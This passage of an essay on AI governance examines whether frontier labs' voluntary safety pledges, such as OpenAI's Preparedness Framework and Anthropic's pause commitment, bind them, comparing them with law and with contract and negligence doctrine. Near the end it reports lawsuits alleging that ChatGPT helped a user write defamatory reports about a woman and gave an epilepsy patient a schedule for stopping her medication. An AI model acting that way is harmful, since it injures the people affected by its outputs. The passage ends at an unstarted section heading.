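OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to continue developing only those whose score was "high" or below. The rule made no exception for what other companies did.

The version of 15 April 2025 replaced those scores and added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve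 less.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company was quietly reducing its commitments. He cited another change in the same revision, which dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models (those trained further for a particular use). OpenAI's clause about rivals could also produce a race to the bottom, with each company staying slightly safer than the one below it. Anthropic (2023) wanted to avoid such a race, and in its first policy it refused to relax its standards in response to other companies' models, because the danger from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous too.

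Even so, OpenAI was free to revise its promise by adding the clause. It had called the first framework a living document, it announced the new condition before using it, and the clause did not by itself lower any safeguard. Since April 2025 OpenAI's promise has been conditional, and people who read it know roughly when OpenAI might do less. OpenAI would breach the new promise if it used the clause in secret, or if its safeguards fell to the rival's level.

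### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the most explicit of these promises. Anthropic committed to pause developing more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level of danger they posed. It expected the requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it said in the same document that the framework would change over time through a formal process. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

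Those versions contained escape clauses. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version had a much broader clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make a case to the US government for regulation.

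Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept a promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

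- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it does at least as well as they do.

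Anthropic's stated reason was that a single careful company cannot solve the collective problem. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, added two more. First, Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well reach the next danger thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. Second, the prospect of a pause put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that a model was below the threshold. He did not think they had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

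The commenter who had heard about the mast called the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise", but accepted that the text had always let Anthropic revise the policy. Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were more sympathetic. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to retain a commitment it would not follow, and pointed out that the company had not lowered any existing safeguards. But they also thought Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and had failed to correct it. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

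Anthropic did not use its escape clause, so the change depends on its general power to revise. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Judged by the text alone, the revision was permitted, and it ended the unconditional part of the promise and left a narrower, conditional one.

Evidence of what Anthropic promised also comes from outside the text. Karnofsky always thought of the first policy as a draft to improve on, and was frustrated that people saw it as a "sacred cow". Many of those people thought such a policy was meant to be hard to change. In Hume's terms, the two sides disagreed about the convention, and Anthropic benefited from the stricter reading for more than two years. That looks like a failure of the due care Scanlon described. People who joined the company or defended it because its staff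 told them it would pause have a stronger complaint. If the staff spoke for Anthropic, the company broke a promise to those people when it told them it would no longer be bound.

### The statement of November 2026

The criticism became much louder when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. It also says that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center gave the dropped commitments to pause as one of its main examples. At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and the total later passed 1,000, according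 to the Center's *AISN #86*. Kolodny and Wallace, the critics of Scanlon's principle, both signed.

It is fair to say that the February change weakened Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic didn't make it quietly. It published the new policy with its reasons, and Karnofsky defended it at great length the same day. The complaint about branding is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic earned its reputation for self-restraint partly through the old promise and can keep that reputation after the promise is gone.

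*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. But Dario Amodei had answered a similar criticism in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized his reply as saying that the policy changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that Anthropic had taken at a cost to its business, such as supporting state AI laws and putting strong biological safeguards on its models.

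The list is good evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but caring about safety does not cancel a specific promise. The need for flexibility is a good reason to make a modest promise, but it does not release a company from a stricter one unless the company made clear at the time that it might change its mind.

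## How a company's own commitment differs from a law made by the state

Anthropic ended its unconditional commitment to pause by publishing a new document. If Congress had passed a law requiring AI companies to pause in the same circumstances, only Congress could have relaxed it, and Anthropic's rivals would have had to obey it too. Laws and company commitments also differ in who writes, interprets and enforces them, and in where their authority comes from. These differences all matter, but they are less clear-cut than they first appear.

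### Who writes the rule and whom it binds

Voters can remove legislators who write a bad AI law, but not executives who write a bad safety framework. Rost (2026) objected in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results themselves. Government involvement does not necessarily help. Officials and executives negotiated the 2023 White House commitments without public deliberation or a vote in Congress. Wheeler (2026) complained in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the 2026 accord also lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

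But private bodies also write parts of the law. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in every sector, states requirements such as human oversight in general terms. Two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, then turn those requirements into technical specifications. Rost pointed out that this process lacks the democratic authorization that the Act had.

A statute binds everyone in the category it defines, whether or not they agree to it, while the White House accord binds at most the six companies that signed it. Juan Londono, who defended the accord for the Cato Institute, asked what would happen if a new company caught up with the leaders tomorrow and ignored it. This gap is serious because one careless company can release a dangerous model however careful the six signers are. A pledge can also leave out most of its signers' products. According to the White House's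 *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful than any then released, so GPT-4 fell outside them.

Still, a pledge can affect companies that never signed it. Londono thought that courts might treat the accord as normal industry practice and hold other companies to it, although this would take time. Customers can have a similar effect. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary federal framework for frontier AI. The law firm Venable wrote in *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) that taking part might become "a market expectation". A company that needs customers who expect this would have little choice but to take part, even without a legal duty.

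### Who can change, interpret and enforce it

Anthropic can publish a policy revision on the day it takes effect, while a legislature has to hold votes before it can change a law, which gives opponents time to object. But some state rules are easy to change. In January 2025, President Trump revoked federal AI safety requirements that the previous administration had set by executive order. Even a treaty may be easy to leave. Rost gives the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a country can leave on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. A contract with a 60-day notice clause protects a customer for almost as long if the company changes its mind.

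The companies that made the 2023 pledge said they intended to keep it until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. This gave outsiders an end point to hold them to, but because the companies stated only an intention, they kept some freedom to stop earlier.

A company can gain even more freedom by interpreting its commitment than by revising it, because it can do less without changing a word. The signers of the White House accord, for example, decide for themselves what "robust" means. When a company and a regulator disagree about a statute, a court can decide, but the company often has to interpret the statute for itself before any case gets to court. Most providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act assess their own compliance, and the Act requires an outside assessment only for biometric identification, such as facial recognition.

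Rost's example of weak enforcement is Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision, which some observers thought weakened several commitments. No outside body could make Anthropic justify the change or penalize it. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recall a medical device that uses AI or withdraw permission to sell it. But a law also needs someone to enforce it. Fourteen of the EU's 27 member states had not named any national authorities by the AI Act's deadline. The state can also sometimes enforce a company's own commitments, for instance when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a broken commitment as deception.

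### When a public statement becomes law

A statute gets its authority from a constitution and a legislature, so it binds even the companies that lobbied against it, while a company's commitment gets whatever authority it has from the company's own decision. In international law, though, a state can create a legal duty just by announcing it.

Between 1966 and 1972, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland. Australia said fallout was landing on its territory, and in May 1973 it asked the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, to order France to stop. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, refused to appear, and tested again in 1973 and 1974.

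Meanwhile, French officials began to talk about stopping atmospheric tests. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. The French embassy in New Zealand added that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that he had made it clear that this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and confirmed that he had left out the embassy's qualifying phrase.

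Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that France was still reserving the right to test, and that "in legal terms" Australia had nothing to protect it. In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed. It held that France's own statements bound it to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, so Australia already had what it wanted. The Court did not decide whether the earlier tests were lawful.

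In 2006 a United Nations body of legal experts set out the rule in more detail in the International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006). The judgment and the Commission's principles together give these conditions:

- *Intention.* The state must intend to bind itself legally. A court works this out from the words and the circumstances.
- *Publicity.* The state makes the declaration publicly. It may address the whole world, as France did, or particular states.
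- *Authority.* The speaker must have the power to bind the state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister has it automatically, while other officials may have it within their own fields.
- *Clear and specific terms.* If the scope of the duty is in doubt, a court chooses the narrower reading.

A state's declaration can create a duty even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return, and it can be spoken. Once the duty exists, the state can't withdraw from it arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about withdrawing, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

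A strongly worded statement does not always meet these conditions. The president of Mali told a journalist that his country would accept a commission's ruling on a disputed frontier even if the line ran through Mali's capital. In 1986 the Court held that the statement did not bind Mali.

The rule fits Raz's account of promising better than Scanlon's. France had communicated an intention to bind itself, but Australia didn't believe France, so it lacked the assurance that Scanlon's principle requires. The fit is imperfect because the Court also stressed trust between states, and the Commission admitted that it is often hard to tell whether a state's duty comes from its intention or from the expectations it raised.

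### Why the rule does not cover companies

An AI company could meet several of these conditions. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, for example, was public and fairly specific, and it came from people who could speak for the company. But the rule covers only states, and tradition is not the only reason.

States have no legislature above them, so if their declarations could not bind them, it might be impossible to put an unwilling state like France under such a duty without a treaty. A company is subject to national law, which already gives it ways to bind itself, such as contracts. A legislature can also impose a duty on a company that doesn't want one. States make law for themselves by signing treaties, and the International Law Commission treated the power to make binding declarations as similar to that power. Companies have no comparable role in making international law. A country also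 could not sue a company at the International Court of Justice, since only states can be parties to its cases.

National courts could in theory adopt a similar rule for companies, because a company that asks for the public's trust seems as answerable for its words as a state is. The rule against arbitrary withdrawal might still give the public little protection, because Anthropic said from the start that its policy would change through a formal process, and Google said that its list of refusals might evolve. A court would have to weigh those warnings against the reliance of employees who took or kept a job because of the promise.

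President Trump can bind the United States by a declaration, unlike the six executives who signed the White House accord with him. But the accord sets out tasks for companies, and the passages about those tasks contain no clear and specific promise by the United States.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

France created a legal duty partly through a press conference, while the AI Act became law before many countries had anyone to enforce it. Simply sorting documents into law and everything else would miss such differences. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal used a finer scheme in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), which rates an international arrangement on three dimensions:

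- *Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds the parties.
- *Precision* is how exactly it defines what they have to do.
- *Delegation* is how far the parties have given third parties the authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and an arrangement can be high on one and low on another. Hard law is high on all three. *Soft law* is weaker on at least one, so in Abbott and Snidal's usage a binding treaty can be soft if its terms are vague. Many writers use *soft law* more narrowly, for written norms meant to guide conduct but not legally binding in themselves.

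Abbott and Snidal regarded soft law as a useful alternative to hard law, not a failed version of it. States often choose it because it is easier to agree on, limits their independence less, and leaves room to learn about a problem that nobody understands well yet. Hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences.

The scheme was designed for relations between states, but it also works reasonably well for AI companies. The table applies it to the White House accord, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and three instruments that involve the state more directly. Companies can sign the first of these, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The second is the agreement OpenAI made with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it restructured its business. The third is SB 53, a 2025 California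 statute about the most capable models.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Low: it creates no legal duty, though "committed to doing this" is close to a moral promise. | Low to medium: the four layers are clear, but "robust" has no definition. | Low: an auditor examines the controls, but no outsider can settle a dispute. |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Low: Anthropic can revise it at any time. | Medium: it gives a schedule for risk reports, but a "strong argument" about risk is open to dispute. | Low: Anthropic judges its own compliance, and its board approves changes. |
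| EU code of practice | Medium: signing is optional, but the AI Act binds companies either way. | Medium: it sets out steps for assessing risks, but companies choose many of their own thresholds. | Medium to high: an EU office supervises companies, and the European Commission can fine them under the Act. |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Medium to high: OpenAI signed it with the official who oversees charities in the state. | Medium: it is clearer about who oversees safety than about how safe a model must be. | Medium: the attorney general monitors OpenAI but is also the other party to the agreement. |
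| SB 53 | High: it is a statute. | Medium: it is exact about reporting incidents, but companies write their own frameworks. | High: the attorney general can ask a court for penalties. |

SB 53 is not much more precise than Anthropic's policy, because companies write much of what the statute requires them to follow. The state mostly adds obligation and delegation. Precision, obligation and delegation also don't measure who has to follow a rule, so an agreement could be high on all three and still bind only six companies.

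### The dispute over the White House accord

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin judged the accord by whether it is effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Its four layers might be effective if companies took them seriously, and Martin thought the document contained promising ideas. The deadlines that Reuters reported two months later made compliance easier to verify. But nobody has the authority to monitor the companies or penalize a breach.

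Martin also argued that the accord does not change commercial incentives. He distinguished between whether companies should slow down to work on safety and whether they will. Their leaders may sincerely believe they should, but a company has limited money, staff and computing power, and moving them to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making models more capable. Martin cited a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion. Losses that large give a company a strong reason to spend on whatever customers will pay for.

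Aalok Mehta was more hopeful about incentives in an interview WBOI broadcast the day after the signing. He said that companies want people to use their products, and that polls in the United States and Europe show widespread scepticism about AI. He added that many people inside the companies are worried. These incentives are real, but a company can gain public trust by seeming safe, because customers can't easily tell good internal controls from bad ones.

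Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono defended the accord for its flexibility. AI changes quickly, and detailed rules made in advance can hold back innovation. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who does not need a government licence. The auditor may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. If something does go wrong, the public and the courts will be better able to tell recklessness from an accident. Londono also thought the FTC could punish companies for breaking a public commitment, which would give the government enough "teeth".

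Londono worried about how the government might enforce the accord. The accord doesn't specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and it doesn't limit the penalties. Londono asked whether the penalties might include using export controls to keep a company's models off the market, and gave Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example. The government can do a lot of damage to a company's business. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wrote that two of America's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government.

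Martin fears that nobody will enforce the accord, while Londono fears that the executive will enforce it however it likes. Both problems arise because no independent body decides whether a company has complied and what should happen if it has not. A statute could create such a body and limit its powers, which would protect companies as well as the public.

Flexibility is a good reason to leave some details of a rule open, but not to make the rule unenforceable. The FDA, for example, can agree in advance to a range of changes that the maker of an AI medical device may make after approval. The maker needs a new review only if it goes outside that range, so the limits remain binding even as the product changes. Congress could similarly require AI companies to undergo audits and let a regulator update the standards.

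Nautilus reported that in mid-September Dario Amodei, one of the accord's signers, called for regulation of all frontier AI companies in the United States, with compulsory transparency and outside audits. The accord followed about two weeks later. That speed is probably the best argument for it, since Congress could hardly have passed a careful law in that time.

### Accountability and domination

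In April 2026, five months before the accord, Rost compared voluntary commitments by AI companies with five other arrangements. Two of Rost's criteria are directly relevant to how a commitment differs from a law. *Accountability* requires an independent body that can find out what a company does, make it justify its actions, and impose consequences. *Non-domination*, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. The people affected need a practical way to challenge decisions and get them reviewed or overridden.

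Rost used a four-point scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing:

| Arrangement | Accountability | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| Software that assesses offenders for US courts | Strained | Strained |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections | Strong | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Strained |
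| Voluntary commitments by AI companies | Failing | Failing |

These are one person's judgements, and Rost accepts that another analyst might reasonably disagree about borderline cases. The claim that voluntary commitments completely fail all three conditions for accountability seems slightly too harsh, because companies publish some test results and critics sometimes embarrass them into explaining themselves. But companies choose what to publish, and critics cannot impose a penalty.

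Rost also warned that the comparison can't show why voluntary commitments did so badly. They might be weak because they are voluntary, or because the models they cover are so capable that anyone would struggle to oversee them. The British institute also tests frontier models, yet Rost rated its accountability adequate, mainly because it publishes its evaluations and answers to Parliament. That is some evidence for the first explanation. However, the institute cannot block a release, and companies can refuse to give it access.

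The accord may improve accountability a little, because an external auditor should learn things that a company would otherwise keep to itself. But under the text ANI quoted, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public may learn very little.

A company's own commitment does less about domination, because people a model might harm still cannot challenge its release. State law does not automatically solve this either. Rost rated the AI Act as strained partly because civil society groups cannot get the data they need to audit high-risk systems. Londono's complaint about unlimited sanctions is also about domination, in this case of the companies. A law that let the president punish AI companies at will would make them easier to control, but it would not give the public any more say over what they release.

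## When can someone sue over a broken pledge?

People harmed by an AI model may be able to sue the company that made it, even if no legislature has passed a law about AI. Courts have long enforced some promises and awarded damages for carelessness, and the same rules apply to AI companies.

Suppose a company publishes this sentence on its website: "We will not deploy a model above level X without safeguard Y." Y is a system that detects users who are planning to hurt someone and cuts off their access. The company then deploys a model above level X without Y, and five people want to sue:

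- a *user*, who pays for a monthly subscription
- a *business customer*, which built its own product on the model
- a *bystander*, whom a stranger injured with the model's help
- an *employee*, who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge
- a *donor*, who gave the company money when it was a nonprofit

Some of them might also complain that the company misled them as consumers or investors, but separate rules cover deception.

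### Promises to the whole world

A contract normally needs an offer, an acceptance and *consideration*, which is something each side gives or promises in return for the other's promise. English courts also ask whether the parties intended to be legally bound. A statement addressed to nobody in particular can meet these tests, and the English Court of Appeal enforced one in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892).

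The company sold a device for inhaling carbolic acid. During an influenza epidemic, it advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the device three times a day for two weeks. It added that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought one, used it as directed for about two months, and caught influenza.

The company argued that its advertisement was *puffery*, meaning praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. The judges disagreed because the deposit showed that the company was serious. The company also argued that nobody can make a contract with the whole world, that Carlill had never told it she accepted, and that she had given nothing in return, which the law calls *consideration*. The judges held that an offer to the world becomes a contract with anyone who meets its conditions, and that someone who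 offers a reward doesn't expect people to write first. They found that Carlill had given consideration by taking the trouble to use the ball as the company asked.

The user's case is weaker than Carlill's because the advertisement offered readers a specified reward for doing something, while the pledge does not depend on anyone doing anything. The user would have a better case if the company had written "subscribe, and we will not deploy a model above level X without safeguard Y". The pledge might also be part of the terms she accepted when she signed up, but companies often state that those terms are the whole agreement, which makes it harder to rely on anything else on the website. A warning that the safety framework could change would also suggest that the company did not intend to be bound, whereas the £1,000 deposit suggested that Carlill's advertiser did.

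A user who proves a contract may still not win much. The contract in Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co fixed the sum at £100, but contract damages usually put the claimant where she would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A user who was not hurt by the missing safeguard has perhaps lost only part of her subscription fee. A court can order a company to keep its promise, but usually only when money would not be an adequate remedy.

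The business customer is better placed because it can negotiate. It might ask for a term requiring the company to follow its safety framework "as published on 1 January" rather than "as amended from time to time". The two sides can also agree on a reasonable sum for the company to pay if it deploys without a promised safeguard, so that the customer doesn't have to prove its exact loss. But a large AI company may refuse such terms, or agree to them and cap its liability at a few months' fees.

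Scots law does not require consideration. A promise binds the person who makes it, even if nobody accepts it, as long as that person intended to be legally bound. The International Court of Justice applied a similar rule to France's announcements about nuclear tests. Most such promises in Scots law have to be in writing, but a 1995 statute makes an exception for those made in the course of business. A Scottish user would still have to show that Scots law governed the pledge and that the company meant to take on a legal duty. A published right to revise the pledge would make that intention difficult to prove.

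### Acting on a promise

The employee gave up a better salary because of the pledge. Under a doctrine called *promissory estoppel*, American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if someone has acted on it. The rule is usually stated as it appears in section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A promise binds if the person making it should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy.

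In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), a man in Nebraska promised his granddaughter $2,000 in writing and told her that none of his other grandchildren worked and she didn't have to either. She quit her job as a bookkeeper. He died without paying her, and the court made his estate pay, even though she had given him nothing in return.

The employee has a similar argument, especially if a recruiter mentioned the pledge when offering her the job. Scanlon's principle of fidelity would protect her if she had only wanted the assurance and received it, but a court would also want evidence that she acted on it, such as the other job offer. If she won, she would probably receive the pay she had lost, though the model would still be in use without Y.

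She would have more trouble if the company ended the pledge before it deployed the model. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that it would find them other positions if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. Six years later it ended the policy, although no such change had occurred. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it does not take away benefits employees have already earned.

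Many of the largest AI companies are in California, and their safety policies usually have no end date. A company there could probably end such a promise to its staff by announcing the change in advance. If it deployed a model first and revised the policy afterwards, *Asmus* would help it much less, because it would have given no notice.

English law gives the employee less protection. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a man promised his wife £100 a year during their divorce but never paid. The Court of Appeal held that she could not sue on the promise because she had given no consideration for it. In England, promissory estoppel can stop someone from insisting on a right after promising not to, but it generally does not create a new claim.

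### Promises made for someone else's benefit

A bystander has no contract with the company, but may be able to enforce the pledge if it appears in a business customer's contract with the company. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended to give him that right, and call him a *third-party beneficiary*. Proving that he would have been safer if the company had kept its word is not enough.

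*Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009) shows how hard it can be to sue over a broken pledge. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua made goods for Wal-Mart's suppliers. Wal-Mart's contracts required the suppliers to follow a code of conduct on pay, working hours, and forced and child labour. Wal-Mart also stated in the code that it "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspecting factories. The workers alleged that suppliers often violated the code, that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that workers were often coached on how to answer the auditors.

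A federal appeals court dismissed the workers' claims against Wal-Mart. The sentence about inspections was under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the judges concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without promising to inspect. In Hohfeld's terms, it had a liberty to inspect but no duty to do so. The suppliers' promise to treat workers properly did not give the workers a claim against Wal-Mart. Their negligence claims also failed, partly because Wal-Mart had not undertaken to protect them.

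"We will not deploy" is a clearer promise than Wal-Mart's sentence about inspections. However, the company made that promise to the customer, so the bystander would have difficulty suing over it. A contract could give people like him a right to sue, but commercial contracts often expressly rule this out.

Members of the public may be unable to enforce a promise that a company makes to a government. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the federal government had paid three companies to train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles. The companies failed to provide the jobs, and residents sued. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts because the government, although it meant the programme to help people like them, had not intended to give them a right to sue. So even if the White House accord were a contract between the AI companies and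 the United States, members of the public probably could not enforce it.

### Protection that a company chose to provide

The bystander's best argument is probably negligence, which doesn't require a contract. He must show that the company owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused his injury.

A voluntary promise can help establish the duty. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there. But the US Supreme Court held that once the Coast Guard had chosen to do so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

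The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on wrongs such as negligence, has two sections on cases where someone undertakes a service that he should recognize as necessary to protect people or property, and then performs it carelessly. Under section 323, he is liable for physical harm to the person he undertook to help if his carelessness increased the risk of harm, or if that person was harmed because she relied on him.

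Section 324A covers harm to a third person, like the bystander. It requires one of three things:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The defendant had undertaken to perform a duty that somebody else owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the injured person, or the person receiving the service, relied on the undertaking.

The company might reply that it never installed Y and so never began to protect anyone. The American Law Institute deliberately left open whether a promise is enough under section 323 if the person who made it has done nothing to perform it. A company that ran Y for a year and then switched it off without telling anyone would be in a position closer to the Coast Guard's.

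The bystander would also have difficulty showing that the broken promise increased the risk, because many courts compare the danger with what it would have been if the defendant had never offered protection. The model is equally dangerous without Y whether or not the company promised Y. He can't easily claim reliance either if he never saw the pledge, but under section 324A he can use someone else's reliance. If the business customer removed its own system for spotting violent users because the company had promised Y, and one of those users injured him, he has a much better case.

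The person suing can also avoid these problems by arguing that deploying the model was itself careless. People usually have to take reasonable care, whether or not they have promised to. The pledge would then help show what a careful company would have done.

### Group policies and Vedanta

One company may publish a safety framework while another deploys the model. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar division between companies in *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019). About 1,800 villagers in Zambia said a copper mine had polluted their water and land. A Zambian company ran the mine, but the villagers also sued its British parent, Vedanta, in England.

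A parent company is not automatically responsible for what its subsidiary does. The villagers pointed to a published report in which Vedanta described its responsibility for environmental standards across the group and how it trained staff and monitored compliance. Lord Briggs wrote that a parent may owe a duty of care to outsiders if it takes active steps to make its subsidiaries follow group-wide policies. The same duty may arise if it publicly claims to supervise them but doesn't, because its inaction may amount to "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

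That second possibility helps people who sue AI companies, because a company could not escape the duty by failing to do what it said it did. But the Court decided only that the villagers had an arguable case and could bring it in England. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no English court decided whether the company owed the villagers a duty or had breached one. The pledge is also a statement about the future, which is somewhat different from a claim to be already supervising a mine.

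### A company's own policy as evidence

If the company owed the bystander a duty, the court must decide what reasonable care required. American courts often let a jury consider the defendant's own safety rules, but those rules do not by themselves determine what reasonable care was.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to see a police department's rules for driving in emergencies. It reasoned that an employer's safety rules can show which precautions the employer considers practical and how it weighs them against the danger. *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002) shows the limits of this argument. A customer slipped on a puddle in an Indiana store, and the trial judge told jurors they could treat Wal-Mart's manual as evidence of what the company itself considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company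 may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, and the court did not want to discourage this.

The bystander could therefore use the pledge as evidence that the company knew about the danger and thought Y was practical. The company could answer that Y went beyond reasonable care. Arguing only that no other company used Y would be less persuasive, because American courts can find a whole industry careless. If most companies did use Y, though, that would help the bystander. Londono had this effect in mind when he suggested that courts might treat the White House accord as normal industry practice.

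Plaintiffs already use OpenAI's published policies in this way. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quoted a lawsuit by a woman who says a man used ChatGPT to write defamatory, clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and professional contacts. She says she gave OpenAI his name, explained that he was breaking its Usage Policies and asked it to intervene, but that it chose not to. Her *Complaint* (Doe, 2026) also describes OpenAI's nonprofit parent as responsible for publishing the "Model Specifications", which set out how OpenAI's models should behave. She is suing for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

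She was not the user, so her position is much like the bystander's. The Usage Policies mainly restrict what customers may do, which is not a promise to protect everyone else. Her stronger argument is that she told OpenAI that a particular person was breaking a particular rule. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Bowen Wan's parents are using such a policy differently. Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that OpenAI's Model Spec has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice.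 They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. They filed the suit on 27 October 2026, and no court had ruled on it when City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* appeared.

Even if OpenAI broke no promise and followed its Model Spec exactly, it could lose on this argument if a jury decided that the document should have been stricter about medicine. But a firm rule about copyright does not by itself prove that a firm rule about medication would have worked. The parents would also have to show that such a rule would have saved her.

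Users and their families don't usually need to show that a safety policy is a contract in order to sue. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, Matthew and Maria Raine claim product liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, but not breach of contract.

Negligence is much less useful to someone who has not been injured yet. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii described asking a court to make OpenAI reinstate a commitment to spend 20 percent of its resources on safety research. The plaintiff correctly argued that this would only hold OpenAI to standards it had publicly endorsed, but endorsing a standard does not by itself give everyone in Hawaii a right to enforce it. Four nonprofits relied instead on a California statute about unfair business practices when they sued five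 AI developers in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding promises

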